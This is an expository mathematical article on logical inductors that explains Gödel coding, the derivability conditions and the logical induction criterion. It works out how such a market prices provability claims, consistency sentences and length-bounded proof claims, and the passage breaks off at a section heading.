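# Provability induction: what a logical inductor can learn about provability, including the provability of claims about itself

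## Formal provability, and a market that prices mathematical sentences

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a mathematical language and revises the prices each day. Each price is read as a probability, so 0.9 means 90 per cent confidence that the sentence is true. To qualify as a logical inductor, the process must set prices against which no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, introduced this definition.

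Provability induction is one of the theorems that follow from this demand. If a computer can quickly generate an endless list of provable sentences, the prices on those sentences approach 1 as the list goes on, often long before a search would find their proofs.

Some of the sentences that need a price are themselves about provability, because arithmetic can express the claim that a given sentence has a proof. It can also express claims about the prices, since a computer program produces them. Can a reasoner that must guess which sentences are provable also guess correctly about provability itself, and about its own guesses? The corresponding question about proofs has a mostly discouraging answer. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Martin Löb later showed that such a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those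 sentences φ that it proves anyway. Pricing a sentence commits a reasoner to less than proving it does, so it is not obvious how much of this limitation carries over to prices.

### Theories, theorems and independent sentences

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both explicit enough for a machine to check whether a given text is a correct proof. The running example will be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are axioms of induction, one for each property that the language can express. By each of these axioms, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but a machine can recognise each one. The letter Γ will stand for any consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list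 and which can represent computable functions. This last condition means that, for every program that always halts, Γ proves what the program outputs on each input.

A sentence φ is a theorem of Γ when Γ proves it, written Γ ⊢ φ. It is refutable when Γ proves its negation ¬φ, and independent when Γ proves neither. Γ is consistent when no sentence is both a theorem and refutable. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a theory of arithmetic has independent sentences if it is consistent and a machine can recognise its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the same is true of every extension that meets these two conditions, so adding axioms does not eliminate independent sentences.

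### Proofs as numbers

A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded as a number, just as text is in a computer. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol, then coded each sequence of symbols, and each sequence of formulas, as a single number. Every sentence φ therefore has a code, ⌜φ⌝, and so does every proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation on these codes, and PA can represent computations. So there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y, and PA either proves or refutes Prf(m, n) for any particular numbers m and n.

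The provability claim □φ is the arithmetical sentence "there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)". *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes it from the statement PA ⊢ φ, with which it is easily confused. A mathematician who writes PA ⊢ φ is asserting, from outside PA, that PA has a proof of φ. □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, like "7 is prime", so it can appear as a line in PA's proofs.

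A provability claim resembles the claim that a program eventually halts. A search through all possible proofs will find a proof in finite time if the claim is true, but will run forever if it is false. Logicians call a claim that such a search succeeds a Σ1 sentence, and they call a theory Σ1-sound when it proves no false Σ1 sentences. A consistent theory can fail to be Σ1-sound, because it can prove that some search succeeds when it never does.

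### How a sentence can refer to itself

Self-reference enters through the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, the lemma supplies a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is thus true exactly when its own code has the property A. The construction looks like a trick the first time one sees it, but it is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it in full. It rests on substitution. Take a formula with one free variable, take a number n, and write the numeral for n in place of the variable. A machine can do this, so PA can represent it: let S(x, n, y) hold when y is the code of the sentence that results from putting n into the formula with code x. Now let B(x) be the formula

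"there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and A(y)".

B(x) holds when substituting x into the formula with code x yields a sentence that has the property A. B is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code, k. Let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, D is true exactly when substituting k into the formula with code k yields a sentence that has the property A. That formula is B, so the substitution yields B(k), which is D. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D holds if and only if D has the property A.

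People often describe such a sentence as one that "says of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this phrase, because the lemma establishes only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The equivalence is enough for the arguments about prices.

### What a theory proves about its own proofs

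Reasoning about provability relies mostly on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states them for PA as follows.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. When φ has a proof, that proof has a code, and PA can verify that the code passes the check.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that anyone with a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
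- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. This is D1 again, but now as something that PA itself establishes.

According to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), David Hilbert and Paul Bernays established D1 and D2, and Löb introduced D3.

D1 and the diagonal lemma are enough to produce an independent sentence. Applying the lemma to the property "has no proof in PA" gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proves G, then it proves □G by D1 and ¬G by the equivalence, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, G has no proof, which makes ¬□G true and hence G true. If PA proves ¬G, then it also proves □G, the false claim that a search for a proof of G succeeds. A Σ1-sound theory does not prove false claims of this kind, so G is independent.

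The consistency of Γ can also be expressed in arithmetic. Let ⊥ be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Con(Γ) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which means that there is no proof of ⊥ from Γ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Γ is consistent and contains enough elementary arithmetic (PA contains more than enough), then Γ does not prove Con(Γ).

The theorem has consequences for sentences other than Con(PA). PA proves ⊥ → φ for every φ, because anything follows from a falsehood. By D1 it proves □(⊥ → φ), and by D2 it then proves □⊥ → □φ, whose contrapositive is ¬□φ → Con(PA). So if PA proved of even a single sentence that it has no proof, PA would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. It cannot even prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. For a Σ1-sound theory, □φ is therefore a theorem whenever φ is a theorem, and independent otherwise. An independent provability claim will never be proved or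 refuted, but a reasoner who must price every sentence must still price it.

All this depends on how one writes □ in arithmetic. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a different formula, which holds of φ when φ has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes φ. For a consistent theory, this formula picks out the same sentences as □. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that PA can prove its own "consistency" when the claim is written with Rosser's formula. The second theorem therefore depends on what the theory can prove about the formula, as well as on which sentences the formula picks out. From here on □ is always the standard formula, which satisfies the derivability conditions.

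### Uncertainty about what is already settled

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. The definition of π fixes the digit, so thinking for long enough will settle the question, without the further observation needed for a coin that landed out of sight. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, and mathematicians live with it all the time. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, had a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that month with the help of the AI model Claude, as reported in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

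Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, the probability of B is at least that of A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then the axioms of arithmetic imply the claim about the digit, so a reasoner who obeys this law must be at least as sure of the claim as of the axioms, or, in Garrabrant and colleagues' example, as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, by the same reasoning the probability must be 0. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms therefore cannot give the claim a probability of one in ten, and must give every theorem probability 1 from the start, however long its shortest proof.

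The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law should bind a reasoner only once someone has proved that A implies B. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is the period that matters.

The usual defence of the laws of probability has the same problem. The defence is that a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and so rationality requires following the laws. Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other party does not can already construct a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, keep the idea that a rational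 reasoner resists exploitation, but consider only efficient bookmakers and allow the reasoner to lose to them so long as the losses do not grow without limit.

### The market

Proved sentences arrive gradually through what Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. In their standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs, with D_n as its contents on day n.

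The market is a computable sequence of pricings. On day n, the pricing P_n gives each sentence φ a rational price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares of φ on day n at that price.

The truth may take a very long time to come out, or may never do so, so the market needs a way to value shares in the meantime. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if". It need not respect anything deeper, so it treats a sentence that begins with "for every x" as a single unanalysed block, and it may make "1 + 1 = 2" false until the deductive process has revealed enough. The worlds that remain plausible on day n are those that make every sentence in D_n true, so their number shrinks as theorems arrive. A deductive process belongs to the theory Γ when in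 the end it rules out all the worlds that are inconsistent with Γ, and no others.

A trader is a betting strategy: for each day n it specifies a portfolio of purchases and sales of the form

T_n = ξ_1·(φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

The coefficient ξ_i is the number of shares of φ_i to buy, negative for a sale. The bracket is the gain on one share, its eventual worth minus its price. The coefficients may depend on all prices up to and including those of day n, but they must do so continuously, so that a tiny shift in a price changes the order only slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues build them from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that avoids divisors near zero.

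For example, φ and ¬¬φ have the same truth value in every world, so they should have the same price. Suppose that whenever their prices differ by δ, a trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. The payoffs cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps δ·δ dollars. The order is continuous because it shrinks to zero as the price difference does. The definition forbids an order to buy one whole share whenever the prices differ, because that order would be discontinuous.

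Without the ban on discontinuous strategies, there might be no acceptable prices. The prices have to withstand the traders, whose orders depend on the prices. If a strategy buys φ when the price is low and sells it when the price is high, and its order varies continuously with the price, then at some price in between it does neither. A strategy that jumps from buying to selling may have no such price. Continuity also keeps sentences about the market's own prices from turning into paradoxes.

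Traders must also be efficiently computable, meaning that a computer can write out a trader's strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, or within some fixed bound such as n² or 5n³ steps. The process that computes the prices has no such limit. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and a stricter standard would give inductors that run faster and learn less.

### Exploitation

Add up everything a trader has bought and sold through day n, and value the total in each world that is still plausible on that day. This gives a range of possible net worths. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In symbols, the set of numbers

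W(T_1 + … + T_n), for every n and every world W plausible on day n,

is bounded below and unbounded above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share of it every day. Let t be the first day on which the sentence appears in the deductive process. Before day t, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 50 cents a day, for a total of at most (t − 1)/2 dollars. From day t onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world. The n shares bought by day n are then worth n dollars and cost n/2, so the trader is n/2 dollars ahead. This gain grows without bound while the possible loss stays finite, so the market is not a logical inductor.

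If the price stayed at 0.5 for the first million days and then moved to exactly 1, this trader would end with a large but finite profit, which is not exploitation. The criterion therefore allows mispricing on any finite number of days. But a price of 1 − 1/n on day n would fail, even though it converges to the right value, because the trader would gain 1/n dollars on day n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Now suppose that the trader instead buys a share of the independent sentence G each day at 0.5. The deductive process never decides G, so worlds where G is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible. After n days, the trader is n/2 dollars ahead in the first kind of world and n/2 dollars behind in the second. Because its possible losses have no bound, it does not exploit the market.

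A trader can nonetheless profit from sentences that the theory never decides. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, paying $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the portfolio is worth at least $10. Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to show that the criterion penalizes mutually inconsistent prices, even on sentences that will never pay out. This matters a great deal for provability claims because many of them are independent of the theory.

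### Existence, convergence and coherence

The logical induction criterion is demanding, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm combines the efficiently computable traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which this trader has almost nothing to gain. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion's guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how soon. In the 2016 paper, they describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but it is valuable because it shows that a computer program can satisfy the criterion.

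They also proved that for every sentence φ, the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), … converge to a limiting price, P_∞(φ). If a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

The limiting prices are coherent, which is to say that they form a genuine probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. Three properties are enough to secure this:

- if Γ ⊢ φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1;
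- if Γ ⊢ ¬φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

It follows that provably equivalent sentences have the same limiting price, and that if Γ proves φ → ψ, then the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ. The law that made ordinary probability unusable for a limited reasoner holds for these prices, but only in the limit.

No program can compute the limiting prices. Suppose one could compute P_∞ to any desired accuracy. It could then go through all sentences one by one and keep a growing list of accepted ones whose conjunction has a positive limiting price. By coherence, at least one of the next sentence and its negation can join the list and leave the price positive, and the program could search until it had confirmed one of the two. The result would be a complete and consistent extension of Γ that a computer can list, which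 the first incompleteness theorem rules out. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show more generally that several natural ways of assigning probabilities in a language rich enough for arithmetic lead to probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. Their most natural weakening yields probabilities that are definable but still not computable. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are likewise definable in arithmetic, as limits of a computable sequence, but not computable.

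Computability has another drawback. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty about a true general claim as it sees more of the claim's instances, with every instance included in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no reasoner can do this if its probabilities are computable day by day and coherent in the limit, so logical inductors do not meet Gaifman's condition. This matters for provability because Con(Γ) is the general claim that no number is the code of a proof of ⊥, and Γ proves each instance of it.

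Good behaviour in the limit is a modest achievement. A program that prices every sentence at 0 and changes the price to 1 once it finds a proof also ends up with the right price on every theorem. But on any given day, its prices reflect only the proofs it has found so far. Provability induction distinguishes a logical inductor from this program. A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if a computer can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n, however hard that member is to prove. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take ever longer to find. The second half of the theorem concerns efficiently computable sequences of refutable sentences, whose day-n prices approach 0.

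## The price of a sentence and the price of the claim that it is provable

A logical inductor assigns separate prices to a sentence φ and to □φ, the claim that φ is provable. Provability induction puts the price of φ near 1 if φ is a theorem, and the price of □φ also tends to 1. If φ is refutable, the price of φ tends to 0, but the price of □φ converges to a value that is usually not close to 0 or 1.

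From here on Γ contains PA, so the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3 hold with Γ in place of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorems for sentences in general, and most of what follows about □φ is inferred from those theorems and the derivability conditions.

### Theorems

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of Γ. By D1, Γ also proves □φ_n for every n. If the sequence □φ_1, □φ_2, □φ_3, … is also efficiently computable, provability induction implies that P_n(□φ_n) → 1.

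The sentence □φ_n contains a numeral for the code of φ_n, which is an enormous number. In the most basic notation for arithmetic, the numeral for k is a 0 with k "add one" symbols in front of it, so nobody could write out the code of even a short sentence. In binary notation, with a sensible coding, the numeral is only a fixed number of times longer than φ_n itself, so □φ_n takes polynomial time to write whenever φ_n does.

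Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem that also leads to this conclusion. If a computer can efficiently list programs that all eventually halt, then the day-n price of "the nth program halts" tends to 1, however long the programs run. The theorem applies to programs that search for a proof of φ_n and stop when they find one.

The argument can be repeated. Since □φ_n is a theorem, so is □□φ_n, and its price tends to 1 as well.

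### Refutable sentences

Suppose a very slow program, prg, outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Γ cannot prove this as a general statement. Let ψ_n be the sentence "prg(n) = 3". Γ refutes each ψ_n, because a record of prg running on input n amounts to a proof that the output is not 3. The second half of provability induction covers efficiently computable sequences of refutable sentences, so the price of ψ_n on day n tends to 0.

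The sentence □ψ_n, which claims that Γ proves prg(n) = 3, is false, since Γ is consistent and refutes ψ_n. But Γ cannot prove that □ψ_n is false, because a consistent theory of this kind never proves any sentence unprovable. Γ does prove that □ψ_n is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that Γ is inconsistent. One direction, Γ ⊢ □⊥ → □ψ_n, holds because anything follows from a falsehood. For the other, Γ refutes ψ_n, so Γ ⊢ ψ_n → ⊥, and D1 and D2 then give Γ ⊢ □ψ_n → □⊥.

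The inconsistency price, c, is the limiting price of □⊥. Because limiting prices are coherent, the limiting price of Con(Γ) is 1 − c. If ψ is refutable, then □ψ is provably equivalent to □⊥ and has the same limiting price, so P_∞(□ψ) = c.

This result concerns fixed sentences in the limit. The corresponding result for the nth sentence on day n requires a stronger form of provability induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues call affine provability induction. It concerns linear relations between truth values, such as "these two sentences are both true or both false". Suppose a computer can efficiently write down a sequence of such relations with bounded coefficients, and each relation holds in every world consistent with Γ. Then the day-n prices satisfy the nth relation with an error that tends to 0. This applies to the relation between □ψ_n and □⊥, so P_n(□ψ_n) − P_n(□⊥) tends to 0, and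 P_n(□ψ_n) tends to c.

If c were 0.1, a share of "prg(n) = 3" would eventually cost almost nothing, and a share of "Γ proves that prg(n) = 3" would cost about ten cents. Selling the second share every day would not exploit the market, because □⊥ is true in some plausible worlds, and Γ's theorems never eliminate all of them. In those worlds the seller loses about 90 cents a day, with no limit on the total loss.

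### The floor, and why it is above zero

Only the second of the two implications used the fact that ψ_n is refutable. The first holds for any sentence at all: Γ ⊢ □⊥ → □φ. Coherence then gives

P_∞(□φ) ≥ c for every sentence φ.

The limiting price of every provability claim is therefore at least the inconsistency price c. By affine provability induction, a similar bound holds for the daily prices. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, the day-n price of □φ_n can fall below c only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The price on any individual day can still be anything, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example sets every price on day 23 to 0.

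A floor at zero would be of no interest. That c is positive follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism:

- if Γ does not prove ¬φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0;
- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1.

To prove the first part, suppose that Γ does not refute φ but that the price of φ nevertheless falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 1/2, a second when it drops below 1/4, a third when it drops below 1/8, and so on. The kth share costs at most 1/2^k dollars, so all the shares together cost at most

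1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

Since the price tends to 0, it eventually falls below each of these thresholds, and the number of shares the trader holds grows without limit. Γ does not refute φ, so on every day at least one plausible world makes φ true. In that world N shares are worth N dollars, so the trader is at least N − 1 dollars ahead. The trader is never more than one dollar behind in any world. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

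The earlier trader that bought an independent sentence every day at 50 cents failed because its possible losses grew as fast as its possible gains. Here the price falls, so each new share adds a full dollar to the possible gain but only half as much to the possible loss as the share before it.

As described, the trader breaks the continuity rule, because its orders jump at each threshold. The full proof removes the jumps by making each purchase gradual. For the kth share, let r_k(x) be 0 when the price x is 1/2^k or more, 1 when x is 1/2^(k+1) or less, and linear in between. Each day the trader buys the fraction r_k(x) of the part of the kth share it does not yet own. It still never buys more than the whole kth share or pays more than 1/2^k for it, and it owns all of it once the price has fallen below 1/2^(k+1). Writing out the trades for day n takes on the order of n³ log n steps, so the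 trader is efficiently computable.

The second part follows from the first. If Γ does not prove φ, then it does not refute ¬φ, so ¬φ has a positive limiting price and the limiting price of φ is below 1.

The theorem applies to □⊥ because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Γ does not prove Con(Γ), which is ¬□⊥. Hence c > 0. A sharper result in the same paper gives P_∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)) for every φ that Γ does not refute, where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a suitable programming language, and C is a positive constant. A short program can print "PA is inconsistent", so the factor 2^(−κ(φ)) does not lower the bound much for this sentence. But this result does not give a value for C, so we cannot use it to calculate how far c is above zero.

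### When a price of 1 means that a proof exists

Non-dogmatism also gives an upper bound. If Γ is Σ1-sound, then □φ is a theorem when φ is one and independent when φ is not, so its limiting price is 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second. Therefore, for a Σ1-sound theory,

P_∞(□φ) = 1 if and only if Γ ⊢ φ.

In particular c itself is below 1, because ⊥ is not a theorem.

Consistency alone would not be enough for this. Let PA* be the theory PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA* is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, but its extra axiom is false. PA* proves that PA is inconsistent and that every proof from PA is also a proof from PA*, so it proves that PA* is inconsistent. For a logical inductor over PA*, then, c = 1, so the lower bound on the limiting prices of provability claims equals the maximum price. Every provability claim therefore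 has limiting price 1, including "PA* proves 0 = 1", although 0 = 1 itself has limiting price 0.

Such an inductor meets its own standard, because its prices match the theorems of PA*, but some of those theorems are false statements about proofs. The example shows that one remark in the 2016 paper needs a further assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the limiting price of "Γ is consistent" lies strictly between 0 and 1 because both that sentence and its negation are consistent with Γ. But when Γ is PA*, only the negation is consistent with it. This problem does not arise for PA, because its axioms, and therefore its theorems, are true of the ordinary numbers.

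By non-dogmatism, P_∞(φ) = 1 exactly when φ is a theorem, so limiting prices pick out the theorems without using □. This holds for every consistent Γ, sound or not.

### The Gödel sentence

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G such that Γ ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, the standard example of an independent sentence. Γ also proves that G is equivalent to Con(Γ), so the inconsistency price determines both the price of G and the price of □G.

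Half of the equivalence is already in hand. Γ proves ¬□φ → Con(Γ) for every φ, so it proves that G, which amounts to ¬□G, implies Con(Γ). The other half is "if Γ is consistent, then G". According to Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, proving this inside the theory is essentially what the proof of the second incompleteness theorem consists of. With the derivability conditions it takes three steps, all of which Γ can carry out:

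1. Suppose □G. By D3, □□G.
2. Γ proves □G → ¬G, so by D1 and D2, □□G → □¬G. Hence □¬G.
3. From □G and □¬G, it follows that □⊥.

So □G implies □⊥. Turned round, Con(Γ) implies ¬□G, which is equivalent to G.

It follows that P_∞(G) = 1 − c and P_∞(□G) = c. A mathematician who is convinced that Γ is consistent concludes that G is true and has no proof, which corresponds to prices of 1 for G and 0 for □G. The market's limiting prices favor the same conclusions, but each differs from these values by c.

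G is independent, and the price of □G sits exactly on the floor. This does not happen for every independent sentence. By coherence,

P_∞(□φ) = c + P_∞(□φ and Con(Γ)),

so the price of □φ exceeds c by the price of the claim that Γ is consistent and proves φ. For G this extra term is zero, because Γ proves that it never happens. For ¬G the term is positive if Γ is Σ1-sound. ¬G is equivalent to □⊥, so □¬G is equivalent to the claim that Γ proves its own inconsistency. Suppose that Γ could prove that this never happens if Γ is consistent. Then the theory Γ + Con(Γ), which is Γ with Con(Γ) as an added axiom, would prove that Γ does not refute Con(Γ). In other words, Γ + Con(Γ) would prove that Γ + Con(Γ) is consistent. It is in fact consistent, since a Σ1-sound Γ does not refute Con(Γ), so the second incompleteness theorem forbids this. By non-dogmatism the extra term has a positive price. The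 market therefore ends up with a higher price on "Γ refutes G" than on "Γ proves G", although Γ does neither.

The table sets out the limiting prices for a Σ1-sound theory. The value c = 0.1 is purely illustrative.

| The sentence φ | Limiting price of φ | Limiting price of □φ |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem, such as 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A refutable sentence, such as 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The Gödel sentence G, or Con(Γ) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
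| ¬G, or "Γ is inconsistent" | 0.1 | more than 0.1, less than 1 |
| Any other independent sentence | more than 0, less than 1 | at least 0.1, less than 1 |

### Defect or proper caution?

It is odd that a reasoner accepts every theorem of PA yet never becomes sure that PA is consistent, since Con(PA) is true and most people who rely on PA would readily say so. Checking instances of Con(PA) doesn't help, because PA proves each one. The conjunction of the first million instances therefore has limiting price 1, and conditioning on a sentence whose probability is already 1 changes nothing. In the limit, the probability of Con(PA) given a million failures to find a contradiction is still 1 − c.

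Garrabrant and colleagues explain the doubt using non-standard numbers. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some structure satisfies all of PA's axioms and also the sentence "PA is inconsistent". This structure contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus others larger than all of them. One of these non-standard numbers satisfies the formula for "is the code of a proof of ⊥". No written proof corresponds to it, because the "proof" would have a non-standard length. No ordinary number satisfies the formula, either in this structure or in true arithmetic, so the theorems that the deductive process reveals can never distinguish the two. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices leave open the possibility that PA is inconsistent because no evidence against it ever arrives.

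The proof of non-dogmatism supports this reading. The trader that keeps c above zero gains only in worlds where Γ is inconsistent, and it never collects those gains. The definition of exploitation counts them anyway, because it requires only that a world fit the theorems revealed so far, even if the numbers in that world are not the ordinary ones. So c reflects what Γ leaves open and is a poor guide to the chance that somebody will one day derive a contradiction. Claims that a contradiction has a proof below a given length are priced quite differently.

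The doubt is also useful for conditioning. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues note that it is easy to condition non-dogmatic beliefs on sentences that nobody has proved or disproved, whereas conditioning dogmatic ones can cause problems. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, which is undefined if ψ has price 0. When Γ does not refute ψ, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ as an extra axiom. If c were 0, we could not sensibly condition on the claim that Γ is inconsistent, even though that claim is consistent with everything Γ proves.

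Anyone who finds the doubt excessive can condition on Con(Γ), which then gets the price 1. But the result is a logical inductor over Γ + Con(Γ), and this theory has a consistency sentence of its own, which it cannot prove, and an inconsistency price c′ > 0. The new doubt was already present in the old prices. "Γ + Con(Γ) is inconsistent" is equivalent to "Γ refutes Con(Γ)", and hence to □¬G, so

P_∞(□¬G) = c + (1 − c)·c′.

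If c and c′ were both 0.1, the price the table does not determine would be 0.19. Conditioning again, on the consistency of the new theory, shifts the doubt to the consistency of the theory that results.

Con(Γ) is a Π1 sentence, which means it states that every number passes some mechanical check. A different method of assigning probabilities could become certain of Con(Γ) through a general policy of trusting unrefuted Π1 sentences, but it would then become nearly certain that some true sentences of another form are false. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed this at a research workshop in July 2013, and *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the result. If computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π1 sentence and also meet some plausible conditions of coherence, they converge to arbitrarily low values on some short, true Π2 sentences.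 A Π2 sentence states that for every number there is another that passes a check together with it. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form, because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

This is a strong argument against the policy, but a weaker defence of doubt about any particular theory, since an inductor over PA + Con(PA) is certain in the limit that PA is consistent and incurs no such penalty. However, no logical inductor can be certain that the theory it is currently using is consistent.

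*Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant 2016) shows by example that this doubt can spread to other questions. Take a logical inductor over PA and add an instruction to set all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever reveals a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the instruction never takes effect, but PA cannot prove this. It can prove that the limiting price of ⊤, a trivially true sentence, is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. The inductor's expected value for this limiting price is an average of 1 and 0, weighted by the prices of the two cases, and it tends to 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the inductor would price ⊤ at nearly 1 while its expected value for the limiting price would be about 0.9.

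Garrabrant left open whether some other inductor over PA estimates its own limiting prices correctly. A comment under the post sketches an argument that the error affects only limits. By this argument, assuming Con(PA) should leave the inductor's estimates of prices essentially unchanged for any later day that a program can specify.

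## Claims about proofs below a given length

The limiting price of □φ never lies below the inconsistency price c, because Γ cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof. A limit on the length of the proof changes this. Write □_k φ for the claim that φ has a proof from Γ of at most k symbols. Proofs are strings over a finite alphabet, so only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, and a machine can check them all. If one of them proves φ, the record of that check amounts to a proof of □_k φ in Γ. If none of them does, the record of all the failed checks amounts to a proof of ¬□_k φ. Γ therefore decides every claim of this kind, including the false ones. (The machine must be able to recognise the axioms of Γ, not merely list them. PA meets this condition, and every theory with listable axioms has an equivalent set of axioms that meets it.)

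The search may be too long to carry out. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10^130 strings of at most 100 symbols. Provability induction still applies, because it requires only that the sentences be quick to write down and that Γ prove them.

The limit can also vary with n. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, let f be any computable function, and consider the sentences "φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols". Each of them contains a program for f instead of the value f(n), so it stays short even when f(n) has more digits than anyone could write. Provability induction then works in both directions:

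- if every φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, the day-n price of the claim tends to 1;
- if no φ_n has such a proof, the day-n price tends to 0.

For the slow program prg, which never outputs 3, the price of "Γ proves that prg(n) = 3" tends to c. The price of "Γ proves that prg(n) = 3 in at most 2^n symbols" tends to 0, and the same is true with any other computable function in place of 2^n. Γ also proves "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ" for every φ and k, because either φ is a theorem or Γ proves that φ has no proof that short. Löb's theorem severely restricts when Γ can prove the version without a length limit.

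In some sequences, φ_n has a proof below the limit for some n and not for others. Γ still decides every member, but provability induction does not apply directly. If an efficient program can tell which members are true, replacing each false member with "1 + 1 = 2" gives an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the prices of the true members tend to 1. Similarly, replacing each true member with "0 = 1" shows that the prices of the false members tend to 0. Without such a program, the best price may be the frequency of true members. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 if the digits look random to every efficient method.

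### Consistency up to a given length

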